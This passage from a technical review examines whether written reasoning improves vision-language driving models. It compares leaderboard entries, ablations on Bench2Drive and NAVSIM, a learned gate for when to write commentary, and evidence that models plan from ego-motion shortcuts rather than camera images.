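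Training on traces added 0.18 points, about as much as the Japanese recordings did. Writing a trace at run time lowered the score by 0.04, which is too small a loss to show that writing does harm. If the standard deviation between scenes is about two points, which is a guess, the average over 479 scenes has a standard error of 0.09. Both runs used the same scenes, which reduces the noise in the comparison by an unknown amount.

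Rowe and colleagues therefore dropped the trace from the reinforcement learning stage, which trained the model to output only a path. Xu and colleagues nonetheless list Poutine among the entries that reason before planning. They suggest that such reasoning lets language models benefit from foreign driving data. However, Poutine-Base benefits from that data without generating a trace at run time. Training on traces could still explain why the data helps, but Rowe and colleagues did not test a version that lacked both the traces and the Japanese recordings.

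Poutine-Base's score fell from 8.12 on the validation set to 7.91 on the test set. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a similar drop for another model, from 7.96 to 7.74. The new cities may have caused these drops, but the test scenes may also be harder in other ways, or the teams may have tuned their models to the validation set.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but has kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The table lists selected test scores published up to November 2026, including the three highest.

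| Entry | RFS | Use of language |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 8.135 | Writes reasons |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | None |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 | Writes a meta-action |
| NTR (several models combined) | 8.046 | None |
| RAP (two models combined) | 8.043 | None |
| Poutine | 7.986 | Trained on reasons |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | None |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | None |
| HMVLM | 7.737 | Writes reasons |
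| AutoVLA | 7.557 | Writes reasons |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | None |

Models with and without language are mixed throughout the rankings. In the 2025 challenge, Poutine beat the best documented entry without language, UniPlan, by 0.2 points, but that gap has since closed. Language also gives no clear advantage in the Spotlight cluster, where general knowledge should be most useful. RAP, which doesn't use language, scores 7.20 there, and Poutine scores 6.89.

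The top scores are also close to the 8.13 that the human driver's own path earned on the validation set. The top scores come from a different set, so this isn't a direct comparison, but differences of a few hundredths between them may no longer reflect better driving. Each team can also submit six times every 30 days and publish its best result.

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 with a small vision network. The model proposes 64 paths, works out which parts of the camera images each path would pass through, and examines those parts at full resolution before ranking the paths. The full-resolution examination raised the score on the validation set from 7.87 to 8.07, which is about as much as training on traces helped Poutine.

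Most of the leading teams also train on the score. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which scored 7.91, and DriveMA both use the 479 rated scenes for reinforcement learning, as Poutine does. The part of GGDriver that ranks its paths learns to predict the RFS, although Sun and colleagues describe GGDriver as pure imitation learning. AutoVLA's reinforcement learning instead rewarded low displacement error, and Xu and colleagues say this is the main reason it gained less than Poutine's.

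Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, added their training steps one at a time. Their smaller, 2-billion-parameter model scored 7.741 when it learned only to output paths. Training it to write a meta-action before the path raised the overall score to 7.804, although the Spotlight score fell from 7.09 to 6.83. Extra training on meta-actions and 240,000 questions about driving raised the overall score to 7.893, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 8.060. The gain from each step depends on which steps came before it. Reinforcement learning added 0.167 after the extra training, but 0.201 without it (from 7.804 to 8.005).

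| Change | Model | Scenes | Effect on RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a trace at run time | Poutine-Base | Validation | −0.04 |
| Training on traces | Poutine-Base | Validation | +0.18 |
| Adding Japanese driving | Poutine-Base | Validation | +0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | Poutine | Test | +0.08 |
| Writing a meta-action first | DriveMA-2B | Test | +0.06 |
| Extra training on driving decisions | DriveMA-2B | Test | +0.09 |
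| Reinforcement learning | DriveMA-2B | Test | +0.17 |
| Combining several models | NTR | Test | +0.05 |
| Examining the image along each path | GGDriver | Validation | +0.20 |

These effects come from different models, so they cannot be added up. But nothing here suggests that writing out reasons at run time explains much of the 0.6-point spread between entries. Extra data, reinforcement learning and better use of the images each had a larger measured effect.

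The top entry offers some evidence in favour of run-time reasoning. In Seo and Joa (2026), *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, the researchers leave Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged but control how strongly its trace influences the path. At each of the action expert's ten steps from noise to path, they compute the direction of change twice, with the trace and with the trace removed, and combine the two:

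direction = without + w × (with − without)

Setting w = 1 gives the original model, and at w = 0 the trace has no direct influence on the path. On 358 validation scenes, the score was 8.14 at w = 0.25, 8.24 at both 0.75 and 1, and 7.97 at 2. Raising the trace's weight from a quarter of normal to normal added about 0.09 points. Seo and Joa give no Waymo score for w = 0, but they tested it in closed-loop driving in AlpaSim, where the model passed 252 of 300 scenes with the trace and 243 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In their open-loop test, the error was 3% lower without the trace. Any drop in performance without the trace could also be due to the unfamiliar format.

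For their leaderboard entry, Seo and Joa trained a small controller on 120 rated scenes to choose w at every step. On the 358 validation scenes, it raised the original model's score by 0.07 points, so most of the entry's high score probably comes from Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA trained that model for a different vehicle and set of cameras, and Seo and Joa did not fine-tune it on Waymo's recordings. The entry is therefore the leaderboard's best example of a model coping with unfamiliar conditions. Whether reasoning helped is unknown, because there is no version without reasoning to compare it with.

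### Motional's nuReasoning

WOD-E2E has no reasoning labels, so each team has to make its own. In June 2026 the self-driving company Motional announced nuReasoning, a dataset of 20,000 clips with reasoning labels. Kannan (2026) says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that Motional selected the clips, which total 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving. That is about 1%, compared with Waymo's 0.03%, though the two companies filtered their logs differently. A public challenge was due to start in September, with winners in December.

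Gemini rated the difficulty of candidate clips, and human experts confirmed 82% of the clips it proposed. The labels cover where things are (spatial), what the driver did and why (decision), and what would have happened if the driver had acted differently (counterfactual). As with Poutine's traces, the model that drafted the decision labels had access to the driver's future path.

*nuReasoning* compares versions of one driving model, nuVLA, trained on the same clips with different reasoning labels. The open-loop planning score runs from 0 to 100. It penalises collisions and leaving the road, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and, with half the weight, similarity to the human driver's path.

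| Reasoning labels in training | Writes reasons at run time | Planning score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 64.98 | – |
| Decision | No | 70.91 | 202 ms |
| Decision | Yes | 70.23 | 1,712 ms |
| Spatial, decision and counterfactual | No | 73.09 | – |

As with Poutine, training on reasons improved the score, but writing them at run time did not. The gain from training was as much as eight points, and writing the reasons made decisions 8.5 times slower. The version that writes reasons was trained separately, so this comparison is less controlled than Poutine's. Judging by the component scores, about half of the improvement from training comes from fewer collisions and fewer plans that leave the road, so it is not just closer imitation of the human driver.

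Training on the same kinds of event also matters on this benchmark. Many of the clips show work zones. When the researchers limited these to 20% of the training data and left the test unchanged, the score of the version with all three kinds of label fell from 73.09 to 68.12. This drop is more than half the gain from the reasoning labels, although the limit also reduced the total amount of training data.

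## SimLingo on Bench2Drive with its language switched on and off

Poutine planned no better when it wrote its reasons first, but that test was open-loop. The driving model SimLingo allows the same comparison in closed loop, because it writes a short commentary before it acts but can also skip it. Researchers at Bosch drove it repeatedly through the same simulated routes in both modes to look for an effect on each route as well as on average.

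### Bench2Drive

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, with 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 scenario types. Each route contains one hazard, such as a parked car with its door open, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle, or a construction site that blocks the lane.

The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

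These hazards are rare on real roads, but the models were trained on them. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the official training set has 10,000 clips covering 44 interactive scenarios, the same number as the test. SimLingo's developers collected their own data in CARLA and included extra routes for the rarer scenarios.

A low score on Bench2Drive is also weak evidence of driving skill. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a dummy driver that ignores its cameras, holds a constant speed and steers towards the next point on the route. It succeeded on two of the ten routes in a commonly used subset. They also found that the benchmark's default controller often replaces a model's steering with its own. When they prevented this, the success rate of the driving model UniAD fell from 30%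 to zero, while that of another model, VAD, stayed at 30%. The controller problem should matter little here, because SimLingo's steering follows its own predicted path with language on or off.

### SimLingo's commentary

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a vision-language model with about a billion parameters and trained it on 3.1 million moments of simulated driving. The driver was a rule-based expert, a program with access to the simulator's own data. SimLingo receives only a front-camera image, the car's speed and directions for the route.

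By default, SimLingo first writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why, for example that it should go around a construction site or slow down to stay behind a red SUV. It then produces the whole plan in one step. The plan has one set of points a metre apart, which determines the steering, and another set a quarter of a second apart, which determines the speed.

This commentary is much shorter than the traces of many later models. AutoVLA, one of the models on Waymo's leaderboard, was trained on traces of up to 700 tokens. SimLingo's text is closer to a meta-action and its cause, which leaves little room for step-by-step reasoning.

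The training labels are unusually accurate about why the expert acted as it did, because software fills in sentence templates from the simulator's records, which include the object that the expert's speed rule was responding to. Alpamayo-R1's labels give only plausible reasons.

SimLingo also learned to drive without writing, because 7.5% of the training examples that show the expert's own driving had no language task. This works like reasoning dropout, so when the model skips the commentary at run time, the format is already familiar from training.

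Renz and colleagues trained each version three times and averaged the results:

| Trained on | Writes commentary at run time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, commentary, questions and instructions | Yes | 67.3 ± 2.1% |
| Driving, commentary, questions and instructions | No | 64.8 ± 2.4% |
| Driving and commentary | Yes (default) | 65.0 ± 0.6% |
| Driving only | No | 64.7 ± 3.2% |

Renz and colleagues report that the benefit of writing commentary was not statistically significant. Training on commentary made no measurable difference either, whereas training on traces clearly helped Poutine. One possible reason is that Poutine's traces came from a much larger model and may include knowledge that model added, while SimLingo's templates contain only what the expert program used. Renz and colleagues suggest that reasoning may need more suitable data and training methods before it improves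 driving.

### Routes on which the commentary helped or hurt

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 GPU hours to analyze the commentary's effects. They ran the published SimLingo model on each of the 220 routes several times with commentary and several times without. They counted the commentary as helpful on a route if the success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher with it, and as harmful if the rate was more than 10 points lower.

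By this rule, commentary helped on 32 of the 220 routes (14.5%), hurt on 52 (23.6%) and had no clear effect on the other 136 (61.8%). The overall success rate was 69.6% when the model always acted directly and 66.9% when it wrote commentary on nearly every frame. Renz and colleagues found the opposite. Each difference is about six routes out of 220, so the average effect of the commentary is probably close to zero.

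Ling and colleagues found that the routes where language helped and the routes where it hurt were scattered across the 44 scenario types. The affected types changed when they retrained SimLingo with briefer commentary or with commentary in Chinese, and when they tested a different model, CriticVLA. CriticVLA, introduced in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), drafts a path, criticises it in words and then refines it.

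| Model and commentary | Helpful | No clear effect | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, original | 14.5% | 61.8% | 23.6% |
| SimLingo, brief | 21.8% | 52.7% | 25.5% |
| SimLingo, Chinese | 18.6% | 58.2% | 23.2% |
| CriticVLA | 19.5% | 52.3% | 28.2% |

Harmful routes outnumber helpful ones in every row, which is some evidence that language does slightly more harm than good in these models.

### How many routes would pass by chance

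A route's result can change from run to run even when the mode stays the same, so some routes will look helpful or harmful by luck. To check their counts, Ling and colleagues also applied a sign test. For each route, they paired every run with commentary with every run without it, and kept the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. Suppose that commentary won n₊ of these pairs and direct driving won n₋, with n = n₊ + n₋. If each pair were a fair coin toss, the probability of commentary winning at least n₊ pairs would be

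P = [C(n, n₊) + C(n, n₊ + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. A route counts as helpful if P is below 0.15, and the same test in the other direction identifies harmful routes. The test found 32 helpful routes and 50 harmful ones, almost the same as the simpler rule.

A threshold of 0.15 is lenient. If commentary made no difference on any route, a test with a 15% error rate would still label about 33 of the 220 routes helpful (0.15 × 220) and 33 harmful. The 32 routes labeled helpful are therefore no more than we would expect by chance.

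The figure of 33 is only a rough guide. Routes that SimLingo always completes or always fails can't pass the test, which lowers the number expected by chance. But each run appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, which raises that number. For example, if there are three runs in each mode and the only success is one run with commentary, that run does better than all three runs without it. This gives P = 1/8 = 0.125, so the route counts as helpful because of a single run.

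If both modes complete a route 70% of the time, the route has a 24% chance of being falsely labeled "helpful" with three runs per mode. If 100 of the 220 routes were like this, about 24 would appear helpful and 24 harmful. With five runs per mode, any difference passes the test, and the chance of a false "helpful" label rises to 36%. Ling and colleagues do not say how many runs they used for this analysis.

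They did not correct for testing 220 routes at once, arguing that their conclusion depends on the overall proportions, not any single route. But chance inflates those proportions too, and comparing one batch of direct runs with another would have shown by how much. The surplus of routes where commentary did harm is also uncertain. If commentary had no effect, the 82 routes that passed the statistical test should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 32 to 50 would occur about 6% of the time.

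### A gate that decides when to write

BLUE, the method that Ling and colleagues built on this analysis, provides better evidence that the commentary matters on some routes. It adds a gate to SimLingo, a small classifier that decides for each frame whether the model should write commentary. SimLingo's own weights do not change.

At each frame, SimLingo processes the image and instructions as usual. This produces a hidden state, a list of 896 numbers that represents the situation just before the model writes or plans. The gate converts these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.66, SimLingo writes commentary and then plans its path. Otherwise it plans directly.

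To train the gate, Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo five times in each mode on about 400 of its training routes. They labelled a route as needing language if commentary raised the success rate by more than 10 points. For some training examples, they narrowed the label to the stretches of road where the two modes behaved most differently. None of the 220 test routes appeared in this data.

The gate raised SimLingo's success rate from the published 67.3% to 76.2%, and the model wrote commentary on only 21% of frames. The table compares the gate with other ways of choosing which frames get commentary.

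| When SimLingo writes commentary | Share of frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| On nearly every frame | about 100% | 66.9% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 20% | 70.0 ± 1.5% |
| At random | 50% | 71.0 ± 0.7% |
| Above a set speed | 30% | 71.8 ± 0.5% |
| In complex scenes | 17% | 71.4 ± 2.3% |
| When CriticVLA's gate chooses | – | 71.6 ± 1.0% |
| When SimLingo's own gate chooses | 21% | 76.2 ± 0.6% |

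The gate gains 6.6 points, or about 15 routes, over the model that never writes, which is the fairest baseline. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because the gate learned from different routes and random choices at a similar rate gained almost nothing. Three other versions of the gate scored between 74.6% and 75.2%, so the result doesn't depend much on the details of its design.

Writing commentary therefore seems to help SimLingo at certain moments, but it is less clear whether the content of the commentary is what helps. Writing any text at those moments might improve the car's behaviour, for example by making it more cautious. Ling and colleagues didn't test irrelevant text on the same frames, which would have separated these explanations.

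The gains over standard SimLingo were largest in overtaking (from 67% to 80%) and emergency braking (from 82% to 93%). The rate for giving way, for example to emergency vehicles, stayed at 50%. These figures combine the benefit of keeping useful commentary with the benefit of removing harmful commentary.

Ling and colleagues also calculated the success rate from picking the better mode for each route after seeing the results. They call this rate, 78.4%, a conservative estimate of what selective language could achieve, since choosing frame by frame could do better still. But noise inflates the figure. Suppose both modes complete a route 70% of the time, so choosing between them doesn't help. With three runs per mode, the better of the two observed success rates averages 84%. If 100 of the 220 routes were like this, picking the better mode afterwards would add 6.4 points to the overall rate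 without any real benefit. Choosing the mode using some of the runs and measuring success on the others would avoid this.

Gates also transfer poorly between models. SimLingo did about as well with CriticVLA's gate as with random choices. CriticVLA scored 73.3% without a gate, 73.1% with SimLingo's gate and 76.0% with its own. Ling and colleagues conclude that whether language helps depends more on the model than on the scene. The failure of the rule based on scene complexity supports this conclusion.

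However, the transfer test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Two networks can represent the same scene with different numbers, so a gate trained on one may fail on the other even if commentary helps both in the same places. A more direct test would run both models enough times to rule out chance and check whether commentary consistently helps them on the same routes.

The gate also improved a third model, ReCogDrive, on recordings of real driving. Its planning score was 84.1 with language, 86.0 without it and 87.0 with the gate. But ReCogDrive writes its path as text in one mode and uses a separate planner in the other, so this comparison mixes the effects of language and the planner.

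### The cost of writing in delay

SimLingo takes an average of 1.40 seconds per frame when it writes commentary for every frame, and 0.55 seconds with the gate, which is 2.54 times as fast. Since the gated model still writes commentary for 21% of frames, a frame without it probably takes about 0.3 seconds. The commentary is short, but it accounts for most of the delay. *RT-VLA* (2026) notes that SimLingo's large vision-language backbone also adds substantial delay, so removing the commentary would not eliminate all of it.

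Bench2Drive does not penalise this delay, because the simulator pauses until each decision is ready. The reported timings imply that one second of simulated driving takes SimLingo about 28 seconds of computation. On a real road at 50 km/h, a car would travel 19 metres in 1.40 seconds and nearly 8 metres in 0.55 seconds. The success rates above therefore overstate how well SimLingo would drive in real time, especially when it writes commentary.

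Longer reasoning causes much longer delays. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoVLA* that their model takes 1.07 seconds to plan directly and 10.5 seconds with reasoning. At 50 km/h, a car covers 146 metres in 10.5 seconds, almost the length of a Bench2Drive route. Some developers separate reasoning from action so that the car doesn't have to wait for the text. *AutoMoT* (2026) runs the two at different frequencies within one model, while SteerVLA, covered in a later section, uses a separate model for reasoning.

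### Comparison with systems that don't use language

Several systems without language match or beat SimLingo. The closest comparison is SimLingo-BASE, an earlier model from the same developers with a much smaller network and no language abilities. It succeeds on 66.8% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with SimLingo's 67.3%.

Ling and colleagues also tested the gate on the familiar and altered routes of *Fail2Drive*, which is a better test of unfamiliar situations than Bench2Drive.

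| System | Writes commentary | Bench2Drive success | Bench2Drive driving score | *Fail2Drive* success, familiar | *Fail2Drive* success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Every frame | 67.3% | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| SimLingo with gate | Some frames | 76.2% | 90.6 | 84.0% | 59.0% |
| TF++ | No | 67.3% | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| BevAD | No | 72.7% | 88.1 | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| TFv6 | No | – | 95.0 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
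| BridgeDrive | No | – | 96.3 | 95.0% | 75.0% |

The gate's gain was slightly smaller on the altered routes (4.0 points) than on the familiar ones (4.7 points), so selective commentary did not help more in unfamiliar scenes. Ling and colleagues give no *Fail2Drive* result for SimLingo without commentary, so some of the gain may come simply from producing less commentary.

SimLingo lost 31% of its success rate on the altered routes, more than any other system in the comparison that drives from camera or lidar data. The table's four systems without language all did better on those routes than SimLingo with the gate. Their extra sensors may explain part of their lead. SimLingo has a single camera, while BevAD has six and the other three use lidar. Still, these results give no sign that a language model's general knowledge helps SimLingo cope with unfamiliar scenes.

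### Models trained to choose when to reason

BLUE adds a gate to a finished model, while AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive use reinforcement learning to learn when to reason. Both of the latter use NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recordings in which a program follows the model's plan for four seconds while other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score, from 0 to 100, penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress, safe distances and comfort.

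AutoVLA first learns from examples with and without reasoning. During reinforcement learning, its reward is the driving score minus a penalty for long reasoning, so reasoning raises the reward only if it improves the driving score by more than the penalty. This training raised the NAVSIM score from 80.5 to 89.1 and cut the average running time by 67%. Much of the gain in score may come from training directly on the benchmark's own measure. Zhou and colleagues show examples in which the model stops reasoning in simple scenes, but we can't tell from examples how often it reasons in hard ones. The model's 57.7% success rate on Bench2Drive was measured before reinforcement learning. A later section covers experiments on whether editing AutoVLA's reasoning changes its path.

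Zhou and colleagues also found that learning to reason takes a lot of data. On NAVSIM, models trained with reasoning outscored those trained on paths alone only with 50,000 or more training examples.

In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted scenes into three levels by whether the car was near a road boundary and whether other objects could affect its decision. Their model reasoned in 96% of scenes with both features and skipped reasoning in 84% of scenes with neither.

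| Model after reinforcement learning | NAVSIM score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 88.3 | 0.68 s |
| Always reasons | 88.9 | 0.86 s |
| Chooses when to reason | 90.3 | 0.74 s |

AdaThinkDrive reasons in the harder scenes, but its training encouraged this. The reward starts from the same classification of scenes and favours reasoning in the harder ones unless planning directly works better in the model's own attempts. The harder scenes also aren't necessarily rare, since cars often drive near a road boundary with other traffic around.

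Better timing of its reasoning also doesn't explain most of AdaThinkDrive's higher score. In the hardest scenes, AdaThinkDrive scored 89.8 and the model that always reasons scored 87.8, although both reasoned almost every time. In the simplest scenes, AdaThinkDrive rarely reasoned, yet it scored 90.7, compared with 88.5 for the model that never reasons. Something else about its training must account for most of these differences.

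Training both models with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's score also shrank the benefit of reasoning. The model that always reasons led the one that never does by 2.9 points before this training (86.2 against 83.3) and by only 0.6 afterwards.

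## A driving model that plans without seeing the road

Several of the models described so far drove about as well without written reasoning as with it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation. On ordinary recorded driving, a model can largely predict the next three seconds from the car's velocity, recent motion and route, which leaves little for reasoning or camera images to add. A version of the paper's model that received no images planned as well as one that received images and reasoned about them.

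### DriveMind and its planning scores

Song and colleagues built their dataset, DriveMind, from nuPlan, a large collection of human driving data that Motional released as a planning benchmark. DriveMind has about 50,000 samples from 61 kinds of situation, such as following a slow vehicle or stopping at a crosswalk. Each sample pairs images from eight cameras, all taken at the same moment, with text. The text gives the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a point on the route ahead.

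GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces. It received the recorded lanes, traffic lights and road users, along with the path the driver then took, and explained the manoeuvre. Human reviewers checked 5,000 samples and rejected two.

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, removing different parts of the data for each copy. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of scene, with 200 sampled scenes of each kind. The table shows results for three-second plans.

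| Images | Text inputs | Writes a trace | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 m |
| Yes | All | No | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 m |
| No | All | No | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 m |
| Yes | No past motion | Yes | 82.8 | 87.9 | 0.78 m |
| Yes | Route only | Yes | 57.7 | 81.3 | 2.04 m |
| Yes | None | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 m |

With all the text inputs, the copies scored about the same whether or not they wrote a trace, and even without images. The collision rate was 2.15% for the reasoning copy, 2.55% for the path-only copy and 2.45% for the blind copy, which received no images. Gaps this small could be chance. With a second base model, LLaVA-1.6, the blind copy collided less often than the reasoning copy (2.09% against 3.05%).

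Removing the text inputs hurt performance far more. Any planner would struggle without them, because images from a single moment can't show how fast the car is going. The copy that received only the route was off by an average of 4.05 metres after three seconds. Misjudging the speed by 1.35 metres per second, or about 5 km/h, would produce the same error. Song and colleagues see this result as evidence that the model relies on a shortcut, but the blind copy's high score is better evidence of that.

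Both scores are lenient in ways that help a blind model. The open-loop score combines five pass-or-fail checks, each worth 1 or 0:

score = 100 × M × (2A + 2F + H + G) / 6

A and F require average and final displacement errors of at most 8 metres. H and G require average and final heading errors of at most 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. M requires that at most 30% of the plans in a scene stray more than 6 metres from the recording. These lenient limits alone do not explain the tie, because the displacement errors are also equal.

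In the closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plans while other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that nuPlan's closed-loop score ignores traffic lights and stop signs, so a blind model can run a red light without penalty if it hits nothing. It also lists nuPlan among the simulators that do not support camera-based models. Once the car leaves its recorded path, the images may no longer match its position, which makes the closed-loop tie harder to interpret.

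### A constant-velocity forecast

One DriveMind sample shows how much the text reveals. The car is moving forward at 3.71 metres per second and drifting right at 0.10, in a lane that curves gently to the left. The simplest forecast assumes that its velocity v stays constant:

position after t seconds = v × t

A better forecast also uses the past three seconds, during which the car's rightward velocity fell from 1.27 to 0.10 metres per second. That is a leftward acceleration of 0.39 metres per second squared. If it continues, then:

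metres to the left after t seconds = −0.10 × t + ½ × 0.39 × t²

The table gives positions as metres forward, then metres to the left.

| Time | Recorded driver | Constant velocity | Error | With sideways acceleration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (3.53, 0.32) | (3.71, −0.10) | 0.46 m | (3.71, 0.10) | 0.29 m |
| 2 s | (6.79, 0.98) | (7.42, −0.20) | 1.34 m | (7.42, 0.58) | 0.75 m |
| 3 s | (9.82, 1.89) | (11.13, −0.30) | 2.55 m | (11.13, 1.46) | 1.38 m |

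Even the constant-velocity forecast is well within the limits of the open-loop score. Adding the sideways acceleration nearly halves the final error, still without using any information about the road. A model also receives the route point, which in this sample is 29.58 metres ahead and 10.62 metres to the left, indicating that the road bends.

Past motion can also help a blind model respond to hazards. If the human driver has started to brake for a pedestrian, the model can infer from the falling speed that it should keep slowing down.

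### The same shortcut on nuScenes

Researchers knew about this shortcut before driving models commonly wrote out their reasoning. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 21 numbers that describe the car's motion and a command to go left, right or straight. It received no images, yet its average error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for the camera-based model VAD. Part of its advantage came from the command, which was "left" whenever the recorded driver moved more than two metres left within the next three seconds. Without this hint about the future, the error was 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

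*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset is driving straight ahead. Blanking every camera image given to the driving model VAD raised its average error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving the speed it was given raised the error to 3.19 metres. The images did matter for safety, since without them the rate of predicted collisions with other road users rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and with kerbs from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD writes no reasoning, so this reliance on speed over images does not depend on language.

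Later benchmarks made the shortcut less useful. NAVSIM uses the same nuPlan recordings as DriveMind but drops scenes that a constant-velocity forecast solves, which cut the forecast's score from 79 to 22 out of 100. *NAVSIM* reports 65.6 for a small blind network and about 84 for models with cameras. That network is much simpler than the one Song and colleagues used, but the gap suggests that the tie they found depends partly on which scenes they tested and how they scored them.

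*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving, tested five models, and the blind one had the largest open-loop error and drove worst in closed loop. Waymo selected rare events for its benchmark and replaced displacement error with the Rater Feedback Score. Some developers also filter their training data. *NoRD* (2026) removes clips from its reinforcement learning data if a constant-velocity forecast ends within 0.2 metres of the recorded position.

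*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that nuScenes is still commonly used but recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators. A small improvement in displacement error on nuScenes is therefore very weak evidence that a model's reasoning helps it drive.

### Reinforcement learning and perturbed inputs

Song and colleagues tried to make their model use its reasoning by training it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each scene, as Alpamayo-R1's does. They used 1,000 new samples, with eight attempts at each. Accurate positions and accurate velocities each made up 45% of the reward, and the correct format made up the remaining 10%.

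The open-loop score fell slightly, from 92.6 to 92.3, and the closed-loop score fell from 92.4 to 91.7. These drops are unsurprising because the reward did not depend on whether the path followed the trace. A model that already plans accurately from the text inputs can get almost all of the reward by writing any trace in the right format. Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, by contrast, checked whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre.

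In another experiment, Song and colleagues rewarded traces for mentioning relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users. On average, the traces then mentioned more than 70% of them, but the planned paths still depended heavily on the text inputs.

The researchers measured this dependence by altering the text and leaving the images unchanged. In one test, they added a sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. This moved the end of the planned path sideways by about 8.7 metres for the model trained with GRPO and by 7.6 metres for OmniDrive, a model whose training includes questions about what would happen if the car acted differently. At 50 km/h, the added velocity would shift the path by only 4.2 metres over three seconds, so the models overreacted to the change.

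In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. The traces of the model trained with GRPO often still supported the original direction, for example with reasons to turn left followed by a path that turned right.

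### Is the reasoning a by-product?

From these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that current training makes a model's reasoning an "ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of its plan. If so, changing the reasoning would change the plan little.

The mirrored-motion test supports this most directly of the experiments above, because the same model produced both the trace and the path, and they contradicted each other. But the altered text also contradicted the images, which probably never happened in training. The trace and the path may agree more closely when the text and images are consistent.

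The planning scores are weaker support. Manalu and colleagues object that they come from separately trained models, which may reach the same score in different ways. The path-only copy must plan directly from its inputs, while the reasoning copy could depend on its trace and do equally well. A more direct test is to change the trace while keeping the model fixed, as the next section describes. Song and colleagues added such a test to a later version of their paper, and swapping the trace lowered the open-loop score only from 92.56 to 92.39. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise calls the reasoning of two newer driving models "ornamental".

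Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input, in the model trained with GRPO. In the final layer, 27% of planning's attention went to the text inputs, 19% to the trace and under 2% to the images. They conclude that planning is almost entirely disconnected from reasoning, but 19% is a substantial share, and in earlier layers the trace received more attention than the text inputs did. Attention weights also don't establish how much an input affects the output, since changing a heavily weighted input may have little effect.

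The experiments also didn't include a Qwen2.5-VL copy that had no text inputs and wrote no trace, so we can't tell from the scores whether reasoning helps once the shortcut is gone. The closest substitute is OmniDrive, which does not write a trace before its path. Without the text inputs, OmniDrive scored 57.3 in the open-loop test and the reasoning copy of Qwen2.5-VL scored 54.6. This gives no sign that a trace makes up for the missing information, but the two models differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

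### What this means for rare scenes

The test scenes require little reasoning. Song and colleagues class half of the 14 scene types as hard, and in these the blind copy again matched the reasoning copy (91.5 against 91.3). But the hard types are common situations such as turns, lane changes and heavy traffic. The training data includes samples near construction signs and traffic cones, but none of the test types is about either.

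The shortcut fails when something unexpected requires a change of course and the driver hasn't yet reacted. In the earlier example of a scooter lying in the lane, a constant-velocity forecast gives path A, which hits the scooter. A blind model can't detect the scooter. A model with cameras has to use them to avoid it, and reasoning could then help it choose between braking and swerving. The tie on ordinary clips therefore does not show that reasoning is useless in rare scenes. Alpamayo-R1 gains more from reasons in hard scenes, which fits this account.

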